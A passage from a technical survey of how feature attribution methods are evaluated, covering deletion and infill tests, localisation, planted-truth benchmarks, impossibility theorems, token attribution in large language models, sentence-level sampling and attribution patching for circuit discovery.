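The largest gap between deletion and infill was 44 percentage points. On the task of judging how two sentences relate logically, attention scores for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. The same attribution looked excellent or worse than random depending on how the test removed words. On long film reviews the difference went the other way, with 71.3% for deletion and 91.8% for infill, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a text.

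Gaps of this size were rare. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset with attention scores, the median gap was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. Infill can also bias the result, because the borrowed passages may contain evidence for another answer. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and trusting them most when they agree, as they did for Qwen 2.5 on the sentence pairs (77.3% and 77.5%).

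With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, or about a third. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. In four examples that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the gradient picked out function words such as "a" instead of the adjectives and did worse than every random set. This fraction overstates how often attributions mislead, however. Only two combinations fell below 40%, the threshold for a worse-than-random result in Basu and Chakraborty's charts. One of their reported win rates, 34.2%, has a 95% confidence interval from 28.7% to 39.7%. If the other intervals are about as wide, half of the 18 results are indistinguishable from chance.

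The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. On the sentence pairs, the win rate of gradients on GPT-2 was 14.7%, 24.0% or 68.6%, depending on which of three prompts was used. GPT-2 got only about a third of the answers right with each prompt, so the attributions were for answers that were close to guesses.

Basu and Chakraborty also measured plausibility, the overlap between the highest-scoring tokens and the words that people had marked as reasons for the answer. It had effectively no correlation with the win rate (−0.02 to 0.04). They tested only three models on one dataset, so the two may be related elsewhere, but the result is a good reason not to accept an attribution just because it highlights sensible words.

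### Localisation and the backward game

Localisation tests also rely on human judgment. People outline the object in a photograph, and the test checks whether the attribution falls inside the outline. One version measures the share of the total attribution inside the outline. Another, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside. Both assume that the network identifies the object from the pixels within the outline. A faithful attribution will fail these tests if the network identifies ships by the water around them.

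*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026), an image study, used both kinds of test and pixel flipping to evaluate a new family of backward rules. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players move a counter from the output towards the inputs. The counter stops if it reaches a ReLU that is off. Otherwise, it moves to one of the unit's inputs with a probability proportional to the size of that input's weight, and the turn passes to the opponent if the weight is negative.

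For ReLU(2a − b) at (1, 1), the absolute values of the weights add up to 3. The counter reaches a with probability 2/3 on the first player's turn and b with probability 1/3 on the opponent's. Multiplying these probabilities by 3 and counting the opponent's arrivals as negative gives the gradient, (2, −1). The study proves that the game recovers the gradient in any ReLU network.

A second version, the Routing Game, moves the counter according to the contributions that the actual input produced. It recovers the αβ-rule, a form of LRP that divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts β times the relevance from the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The game adds a temperature τ, which raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before the counter moves, so lower temperatures produce sharper maps. With contributions of 3 and 1, for example, the counter moves to the larger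 one 75% of the time at τ = 1 and 90% at τ = 0.5.

The study chose settings for each method on 50 photographs and tested them on 565 others. The table shows results for a ResNet-50, with 95% confidence intervals. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The pixel-flipping score is the area under the first 20% of the deletion curve, and a lower score is better.

| Method | Share inside the object | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
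|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.481 (0.459–0.504) | 0.556 (0.515–0.596) | 5.91 (5.78–6.04) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.549 (0.530–0.569) | 0.789 (0.756–0.821) | 5.17 (5.02–5.31) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.510 (0.488–0.532) | 0.635 (0.596–0.676) | 5.83 (5.69–5.96) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.558 (0.540–0.575) | 0.965 (0.949–0.979) | 5.81 (5.69–5.92) |
| LRP, γ-rule | 0.711 (0.695–0.726) | 0.842 (0.812–0.873) | 4.53 (4.38–4.68) |
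| Routing Game | 0.719 (0.701–0.737) | 0.763 (0.727–0.796) | 4.70 (4.55–4.85) |

The Routing Game put the most attribution inside the object, narrowly ahead of the γ-rule. Its lead was clearer on a vision transformer, where it scored 0.711 (0.692–0.730) against 0.644 (0.628–0.660) for the best earlier method. It kept this lead on a second set of photographs without being retuned, although the other methods were.

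KernelSHAP's high score in the pointing game comes mostly from how the test treats ties. KernelSHAP assigned one score to each of 80 superpixels, so the roughly 1,000 pixels in its top superpixel tie for first place, and the test counts a hit if any of them falls on the object. When the study instead drew one of the tied pixels at random, KernelSHAP's score fell from 0.965 to 0.825 on the ResNet-50 and from 0.961 to 0.833 on the transformer. KernelSHAP also did well on a test of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, which for this method is about one superpixel. On the transformer it scored 0.823, not significantly below the best result of 0.836.

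KernelSHAP filled hidden superpixels with the image's mean colour, and the pixel-flipping test used the same kind of fill, yet LRP did much better on that test. Using the same fill as the test therefore does not always give a method the best result. KernelSHAP's coarse superpixels may have hurt its result, and so may ignoring the sign of every attribution score. When the sign is ignored, a pixel that strongly lowers the class score counts as important, even though removing it raises the output.

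Better localisation didn't bring better scores on the pixel-flipping deletion test, where lower is better. A sharper map can leave out background that the network used. On the transformer, the Routing Game scored 7.48 with the settings that were best for localisation, compared with 6.43 for AttnLRP. With settings chosen for faithfulness instead, AttnLRP still did better, at 6.12 against 6.78 for the Routing Game.

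The study also replaced the transformer's weights with random ones. The basic Routing Game's maps for this randomized network had a rank correlation of 0.454 with its original maps, the highest of any method. Part of the pattern in these maps must therefore come from the image and the architecture instead of from what the network has learned.

### Planted truth

Synthetic data seem to provide a ground truth for attributions, because the person who generates them knows which features matter. Katakam created three classification tasks, each with 20 features, of which only five or six determined the class. The rule was linear in one task, nonlinear in another, and contained products of features in the third. Katakam trained a network on each task and compared its attributions with scores derived from the task's rule.

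Katakam's own method filters the gradient. It takes the gradient g of the predicted class's score for every training record and averages the products of its entries into a matrix, which describes the directions in which the score usually changes:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}g_k\,g_k^{\top},\qquad e_j=(x_j-\bar x_j)\,(M_K\,g)_j$$

Here x̄ⱼ is the feature's mean, and M_K is M without its weakest directions. The attributions are the absolute values of the eⱼ, scaled to sum to 1. The table gives their rank correlation with the planted truth, then the share of attribution given to irrelevant features. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP here is DeepExplainer, a fast approximation for neural networks, so these results don't measure how well exact Shapley values would do.

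| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient filter | 0.707, 6.6% | 0.516, 24.4% | 0.534, 40.2% |
| SHAP | 0.642, 16.0% | 0.511, 40.9% | 0.466, 49.6% |
| LIME | 0.696, 17.2% | 0.358, 61.9% | 0.230, 62.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559, 24.5% | 0.403, 45.3% | 0.432, 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 0.521, 29.9% | 0.400, 46.1% | 0.431, 53.6% |

The filter gave the least attribution to irrelevant features on every task, and it took at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP. But Katakam used the planted rule to make the labels, and the network may have learned something else.

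An attribution score can move closer to the designer's rule while moving further from what the network computes. Suppose a network has learned f = 2a + 0.5|b|, where b is equally often positive and negative and the designer included b as noise. Its gradient is (2, 0.5) or (2, −0.5), so M has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At (1, 1), gradient times input gives b 20% of the attribution. The filter turns 2 and 0.5 into 8 and 0.125, which reduces b's share to 1.5%. The benchmark would rate the filtered scores higher, but the network does use b, since setting b to zero lowers the output from 2.5 to 2.

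On the two harder tasks, Katakam's networks fitted every training label, including those changed by random noise, but classified only 84% to 85% of new records correctly. They must have learned more than the planted rule, and the irrelevant features may have helped them do it. Katakam left misclassified records out of the scoring because the network may have used other features for them, but a correct classification doesn't prove that it used the planted features.

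The planted truth also depends on a definition of attribution, here gradient times input. For the rule x₀x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives each feature an attribution of 1. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so exact Shapley values would count as wrong on this benchmark. The labels also don't determine the planted scores, because adding the same quantity to all three class scores doesn't change any label.

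Correlated features widen the gap between rule and network. If two features are nearly identical, one network may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general proof, checked with the software Lean, that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can follow every model, stay the same after retraining, and still put one of the two first. Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking more stable, but the average may not describe any single model.

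### What complete and linear attributions can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a different limit, which applies even when the scores are exact and there is only one network. Their main theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes a little, for instance whether raising an applicant's credit score would help. It rests on these premises:

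- The attribution is complete, so the scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- It is linear in a narrow sense. If the network is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve.
- The user's question concerns a limited range around the feature's present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.
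- The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of recognizing each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all the networks that show it. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves this, with 0.5 for each.

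The proof works by constructing networks that differ in exactly the way the user cares about and still get the same score. With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′). Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Function | Score | Just around x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | rises |
| 2x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | stays flat |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | falls |
| −2x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | rises steeply |

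The first three functions get the same score but require different advice. The last has a score of zero, although small changes in x matter more there than in any of the others. When there are several features, the proof uses networks that depend on only one of them. Linearity then ensures that the other features get none of the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That inference isn't valid without further assumptions about the model.

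The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a result about averages. They consider the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and a baseline that is √0.75 or −√0.75 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. Their proposition gives a range of 25% to 50% for this probability.

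That range seems to require a baseline with a mean near zero, which is not part of the proposition's stated condition. For n = 2, a baseline fixed at 0.9 meets the stated condition, but the attribution is then 0.19a − 0.1, which has the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. A baseline close to the input makes the attribution behave more like a slope.

Their experiments are stronger evidence about trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets, then tested whether attribution methods could identify if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on single pixels in images.

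The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity to small enough changes, but it can't be used to determine the effect of larger ones.

### Fixing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the network on it directly. For example, to find out whether a higher credit score would help an applicant, one can run the network with several higher and lower scores and compare the outputs. They used this method to obtain the correct answers for their own experiments, with 20 altered copies of each record per feature. At that rate, a record with thirty features would take 600 runs, fewer than the 2,208 that KernelSHAP used for a single image with 80 superpixels in the backward-game study.

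It is a mistake to read Shapley values or Integrated Gradients as predictions of what a change would do, but the theorem doesn't make either method wrong.

Direct testing, like deletion, can create a record that could never occur, because it changes one feature while holding the others fixed. If several features have to change together, the number of combinations grows quickly. The user also needs a specific question to test. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour in a network with thousands of inputs may still use an attribution to decide what to test first, but the theorem does not guarantee that the features the attribution leaves out are harmless.

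## Token attribution in large language models

A language model takes a prompt as a list of tokens and computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Token attribution usually divides one logit or one probability among the tokens of the prompt.

Each run of a model with billions of parameters is slow, and prompts can be long, averaging 12,374 tokens in one benchmark for AI agents described below. At that length, KernelSHAP would need more than 12,000 runs to explain a single output token, while a backward rule would need only one forward and one backward pass. Removing a word also produces unnatural text, and *ICE* found that the removal method can change which attributions look good.

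### Keeping the same amount of text

One way to soften the damage is to remove tokens at random, with the attribution deciding the odds. An existing test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and sets the rest to zero. It then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, using the Hellinger distance D, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If D₀ is the distance when every token is zero, the two scores are

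$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

For comprehensiveness, the test instead removes each token with a probability equal to its score. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method that gives every token a score of 0.9 does well on sufficiency because it keeps 90% of the text, even though it doesn't distinguish between tokens. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 20 words and 0.087 for DeepLIFT, and 8 words and 0.032 for Value Zeroing.

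Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three tokens on average. With α = 1/2 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6. The ranking stays the same, but every method keeps the same expected amount of text. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random draws at each value, and report the area under the curve. The result still depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, so two methods with the same ranking can get different results.

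The Grad-ELLM paper compares eight attribution methods and a random ranking on three classification and two text-generation datasets. Value Zeroing sets one token's representation to zero at a time, so it takes many runs. ReAGent replaces tokens with suggestions from a second language model, RoBERTa. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention. The table gives the time per film review on Llama-3.1-8B, then the results on Llama-3.1-70B, for which the paper does not report ReAGent.

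| Method | Seconds, 8B | IMDb sufficiency, 70B | Average sufficiency, 70B | Average comprehensiveness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.31 | 0.735 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.715 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Gradient | 0.63 | 0.704 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.698 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 0.694 | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.45 | 0.745 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
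| ReAGent | 17.50 | – | – | – |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 0.721 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random | – | 0.707 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Integrated Gradients took about ten times as long as gradient times input because it used 16 points on the line from the baseline to the input. For the 70B model on film reviews, the random ranking had a higher sufficiency than the gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, probably because a long review expresses its sentiment many times, so almost any large sample of its words preserves the prediction. But random scores also beat three gradient-based methods on average comprehensiveness across all five datasets.

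Extra running time did little to improve the slow methods' results. ReAGent had the lowest average sufficiency of any real method on both smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. However, Huang and Chan had to limit its search to keep the running time manageable. Value Zeroing did best on an ordinary deletion test with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.286 against 0.276 for attention and 0.231 for a random ranking.

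Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, but this lead is not robust. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, using the same scores. On one of the two smaller models, it led only because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which scores were several times larger than on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, plain attention and Value Zeroing had better averages on that model.

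Attention does surprisingly well as an attribution method, given that it only uses weights the model has already computed. This may be partly because masking a token also changes where the model attends. When Huang and Chan kept the attention weights at their original values during the masking test, several methods consistently beat plain attention.

The methods beat the random ranking only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the attributions ranked the wrong tokens highest.

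### Diagnosing real mistakes

An attribution can be useful without describing the whole prediction well, for instance if it finds the few tokens behind a mistake. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to look for such tokens in failures by the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH, EvalPlus (programming) and GAIA2 (long tasks for AI agents).

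The attribution scores explain why a model chose the first wrong token in an answer over a better alternative. Each score is a prompt token's contribution to the difference between the two logits. In one case, the user asks for a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan without commas, and the smaller of two models writes a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The alternative is the word "and". A prompt token has a positive score if it favoured the comma and a negative score if it favoured "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should therefore have a negative score. It did in the 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the smaller one.

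To compare methods, Tan and colleagues took 60 cases where the model's top prediction was wrong and masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until that prediction changed.

Fixing a failure by masking tokens took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Masking fixed all 60 failures with either version of LRP and 58 with the gradient. Tan and colleagues call the difference between the two versions of LRP marginal. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking or a sampling method.

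A fix here means only that the wrong token is no longer the model's top choice. The new top choice could also be wrong, as when one incorrect digit replaces another. Masking may also change the question in the prompt.

Tan and colleagues analysed only failures where replacing one token with an alternative brought the model back to a correct answer and the two tokens' logits differed by more than 1. This left about 196 of 926 failures, or 17% to 41% depending on the benchmark. On IFEval and GAIA2, they excluded about two thirds of the failures because no suitable alternative existed. The exact choice of alternative seems to matter less. When they tried other alternatives in 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

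For most of the usable failures on IFEval, EvalPlus and GAIA2, the researchers judged that the attribution revealed a cause, usually too little weight on a relevant part of the prompt. Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Attribution scores for the prompt tokens cannot show how the model computed the power.

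Reading the maps also took judgment. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH and 47% of EvalPlus on whether the attribution explained the failure. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases. The explanation "too little weight on the instruction" also partly restates the mistake. The scores roughly divide up the preference for the wrong token, so when that preference is strong, the evidence against it must have been too weak.

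The same caution applies to their comparison of model sizes. Larger models corrected most of the IFEval failures, and their attributions shifted towards the better token. Some shift is inevitable when the logit difference changes sign. It is more informative that the shift occurred in the instruction, whose total score was not negative in the smallest model but became clearly negative in the larger ones.

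### Newer alternatives to the gradient

Several methods from 2026 are meant to improve on gradients without running the model on many altered prompts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) takes as its target the vector that the last layer uses to compute the chosen token's logit. The method passes this target backward through the frozen network and multiplies the result at each position by the input token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. In each attention layer, half of the target passes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys.

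Tests of the method on Llama-3.1-8B set token embeddings to zero. The score below is the average probability of the correct token when only the highest-ranked tokens are kept, minus the average when those tokens are removed, in percentage points. Known 1000 contains short factual statements, and SQuAD contains questions about a paragraph. DePass is an earlier method that splits the model's internal states into contributions from each token.

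| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Best use of attention | 19.6 | 72.4 | 11.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The margin is large on IMDb and small on SQuAD, where averaging the attention weights did almost as well. Target propagation was also faster than DePass on SQuAD, taking 129 seconds compared with 5,452.

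The main comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the closest competitor. AttnLRP's rule of halving products gives the same shares to values, queries and keys, and Jantsch and colleagues take their treatment of softmax from AttnLRP. The two methods may therefore give very similar scores. If so, the table is mostly evidence that this kind of backward rule beats older ones.

A different idea is to use second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give token i the score

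$$A_i=M_i\,(0.5\,S_i+0.5\,I_i)$$

M is the token's share of the attention that flows to the output position, S estimates the second derivatives, and I measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. The method is only partly closed-form, because it uses random vectors to estimate S and computing I takes one extra run per token. The score is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output.

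Second derivatives do not solve the problem of flat regions that motivates the method. Pramanik and colleagues give the example of log(1 + eᶻ). At z = −10, the first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045, even though raising z to 0 would increase the output by 0.69. The masking term can detect such an effect because it makes a large change to the input.

Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine methods, including Integrated Gradients, ReAGent and the sentence-based sampling method ContextCite. On Llama-3.1-70B, HETA's comprehensiveness was 9.9, 8.6 and 3.7 on three datasets, while the best competitor, ReAGent, scored 1.55, 1.28 and 1.15. These are by far the largest margins in the recent work, but they come from the older test, which doesn't correct for the amount of text kept. HETA's lead may partly reflect higher average scores.

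They also joined a passage from a story to a passage from a science text and asked a question about the science. Their measure subtracts the attribution on the story from the attribution on the relevant science tokens. On Llama, HETA got 5.10 and ReAGent got 3.78. Under their definition, however, the scores in each paragraph sum to 1, so a method without negative scores could not exceed 1. The reported numbers must use another scale, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

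### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

Instead of blanking a word out, one can ask what else could have stood in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities to average over every possible replacement. For a prompt p and response r, the score of the token at position j is

$$A_j=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_w P(w\mid p_{-j})\,P(r\mid p\text{ with }w\text{ at }j)}$$

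The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and p₋ⱼ is the prompt without token j. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so it does not directly give the probability of w at position j given the rest of the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the probability of w given the preceding tokens, times the probability of the remaining prompt given those tokens and w.

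Suppose only two words fit, the actual one and an alternative, and the response has probability 0.5 with the actual word and 0.1 with the alternative. If the context makes the actual word 80% likely, the denominator is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 and the score is 0.17. If the context makes it 20% likely, the denominator is 0.18 and the score is 1.02. Like the conditional Shapley value, the method measures what a word adds to the rest of the text. A word that readers could guess from its context gets a score near zero, even if the model relies on it.

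The sum needs no random draws or masked text, but it takes a great deal of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt has 1.5 million altered versions. Shilpika and colleagues therefore used only seven prompts and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They compared their scores with five methods, including gradient times input, LIME and ReAGent, on four measures of faithfulness. They describe their results as mostly better than or close to those of the other methods, but give no overall margin.

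One case shows how an attribution score can lead to a direct test. A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama gave a confused answer to a prompt that began with "Passage:", and part of that word had a negative score. The model gave "Sentence" a higher probability. When only that word was changed to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, report that their method far outperforms Integrated Gradients and a sampling-based gradient version of SHAP on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, but their test differs in measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness. They fit a linear rule to the way a model's internal state changes from token to token, extract its main patterns, and rank each token by how strongly it moves the state along them. They then compare the rankings with GPT-4.1's lists of important words for each label. Human annotators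 agreed with these lists about as well as with each other. The formula doesn't use the model's output, so it would give the same ranking for any label.

### Sampling whole sentences

Someone checking an answer against a long document often wants to know which sentence supports it. Sampling also works better with sentences than with tokens, because there are fewer of them (a 5,000-token document might have 200 sentences) and removing one usually leaves readable text.

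*ContextCite* (2024) presents a method that keeps or removes each sentence or other source at random. The response stays fixed, so one forward pass per altered context gives the probabilities of all its tokens together. For altered context k, let vₖ list the sources kept, as ones and zeros, and let τₖ be the log-odds of the response. The method then fits a Lasso regression, which minimises

$$\sum_k\Bigl(\tau_k-c-\sum_j w_j v_{kj}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

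The weight wⱼ is the attribution of source j. The second term penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. If only a few sources matter, the fit can identify them with fewer runs than there are sources, which ordinary KernelSHAP cannot do.

*ContextCite* measured how many sources were relevant to each generated sentence, using Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each of news summarisation and question answering. It counted a source as relevant if removing it at least halved or doubled the sentence's probability. Few sources met this threshold, and a small number of altered contexts was enough to fit a good linear approximation. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves time by using a smaller model in place of the large one. The smaller this model is, the less its attributions match those of the large model.

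A sum of separate weights misses interactions, which are common in text. "Never" and "disappoints" may each make a review look negative, while "never disappoints" is praise. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for such interactions directly. They write the value function as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for every set of inputs T:

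$$v(S)=\sum_T F(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

For ReLU(2a − b) at (1, 1), the coefficients are 0.75 for the empty set, −0.75 for a, 0.25 for b and −0.25 for the pair. The Shapley values follow from the sets with an odd number of members:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

This again gives 1.5 and −0.5. The pair drops out for the same reason as the even part in OddSHAP, but its coefficient still helps predict the output for each coalition.

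A thousand inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, so the method works only if nearly all of them are negligible. The program chooses masks in patterns that mix the coefficients into groups. If a group contains a single large coefficient, the program can identify the set of inputs it belongs to, and subtracting that coefficient from the other groups can expose the next one. Error-correcting codes use the same technique to repair damaged messages. Kang and colleagues applied the method to prompts with around 1,000 inputs, while earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20. It predicted the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately.

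*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reduces the number of runs by a factor of ten. Large interactions in language models tend to come with smaller ones among the same inputs. Decision trees can use this pattern because they split on one input at a time, so they find a joint effect more easily if its parts also have effects. ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets, it predicted the outputs 20% better than methods that don't model interactions, and the inputs it selected influenced the output over 20% more.

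Predicting outputs for many masks is a harder test than a single deletion curve, but the result still depends on how the program masks the prompt.

### Long answers and missing comparisons

No one has yet compared all the leading methods on the same test. Huang and Chan, Jantsch and colleagues, and Pramanik and colleagues each found their own method best on at least one main measure, but they used different baselines and scoring methods. None of their main comparisons includes AttnLRP, and ContextCite appears only in the comparison with HETA, which scores individual tokens, although ContextCite was designed for sentences. The largest model in these comparisons, Llama-3.1-70B, was released in 2024, and many of the tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The rankings may not hold for the much larger models in use in late 2026.

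Long answers are harder to attribute because when a model reasons in writing, each new token depends on its earlier output as well as the prompt. If the model miscalculates a number in the second line and copies it into the conclusion 500 tokens later, an accurate attribution of the final number will point to the second line but won't explain the miscalculation. Tan and colleagues switched off the model's written reasoning on three of their four benchmarks to keep errors traceable, and they leave for future work the mistakes that build up over several steps.

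Attributing a whole sentence of the answer, as ContextCite does, only partly helps, because the earlier part of the answer stays in place when the program removes a source. If the model has already copied a fact from a document into its reasoning, removing the document may hardly change the probability of the conclusion, so the document gets a low score. Generating a new answer after every removal would avoid this, but each sample would then take hundreds or thousands of forward passes instead of one, and the program would have to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

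## Attribution to internal components

Token scores show which words a language model relied on, but not how it used them. For example, when Qwen3 got a digit of (1.0175)²⁰ wrong, no score on the prompt could explain the error. Explaining it requires scores for the parts of the network that did the calculation.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block contains several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, and the MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running total that the bypass connections carry from layer to layer. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a particular behaviour.

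### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching compares two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Jessica". Changing the second "Michael" to "Ashley" gives a corrupted prompt, which no longer offers that reason to prefer "Jessica". The method runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. It then runs the original prompt again, but swaps one component's activation a for a′, the value it had on the corrupted prompt. The component's score is the change in the output:

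$$\Delta=L(a')-L(a)$$

L is a number calculated from the output, such as the logit of "Jessica" minus the logit of "Michael". This method is occlusion applied to internal parts, with the corrupted run as the baseline. Like occlusion of inputs, it misses the importance of parts that duplicate each other.

Activation patching measures the effect of every component exactly, without random sampling, but it takes one run of the model for each component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The choice is therefore between many runs and one formula, as it is with sampling-based methods.

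### The first-order estimate

The formula is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022. It approximates L by a straight line through the original activation:

$$L(a')\approx L(a)+(a'-a)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\Delta=(a'-a)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

A component's score is the gradient times the change in its activation. One backward pass gives the gradient for all components, so the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The method is in effect gradient times input with a baseline, and it fails in the same cases.

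Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions. Its weight on the first is the sigmoid σ(z), where z is the difference between their scores. If z is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of this change is only −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02.

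The estimate can also be too large. If z rises from 0 to 6, the attention weight increases by 0.50. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimated increase is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, even though an attention weight can't exceed 1.

### Poor estimates that still find circuits

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the formula to score every edge, a connection through which one component's output reaches another, and kept the edges with the highest scores. As a reference, they used circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks: choosing the right name, as above, completing the documentation of a Python function, and predicting a later date. They compared their method with ACDC, an automated search that tests edges by activation patching and discards those that don't matter.

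Attribution patching distinguished circuit edges from other edges better than ACDC on two of the three tasks. But on the small Python model, where Syed and colleagues could patch every edge, its estimates explained little of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27).

Both results can hold because finding a circuit only requires the right edges to be ranked near the top. For example, if five edges have true effects of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 and estimated effects of 2, 2, 4, 0 and 0, R² is only 0.25, but the three highest estimates belong to the three edges with nonzero effects. Real models are similar in that most edges have almost no effect on a given task. On the name task, only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

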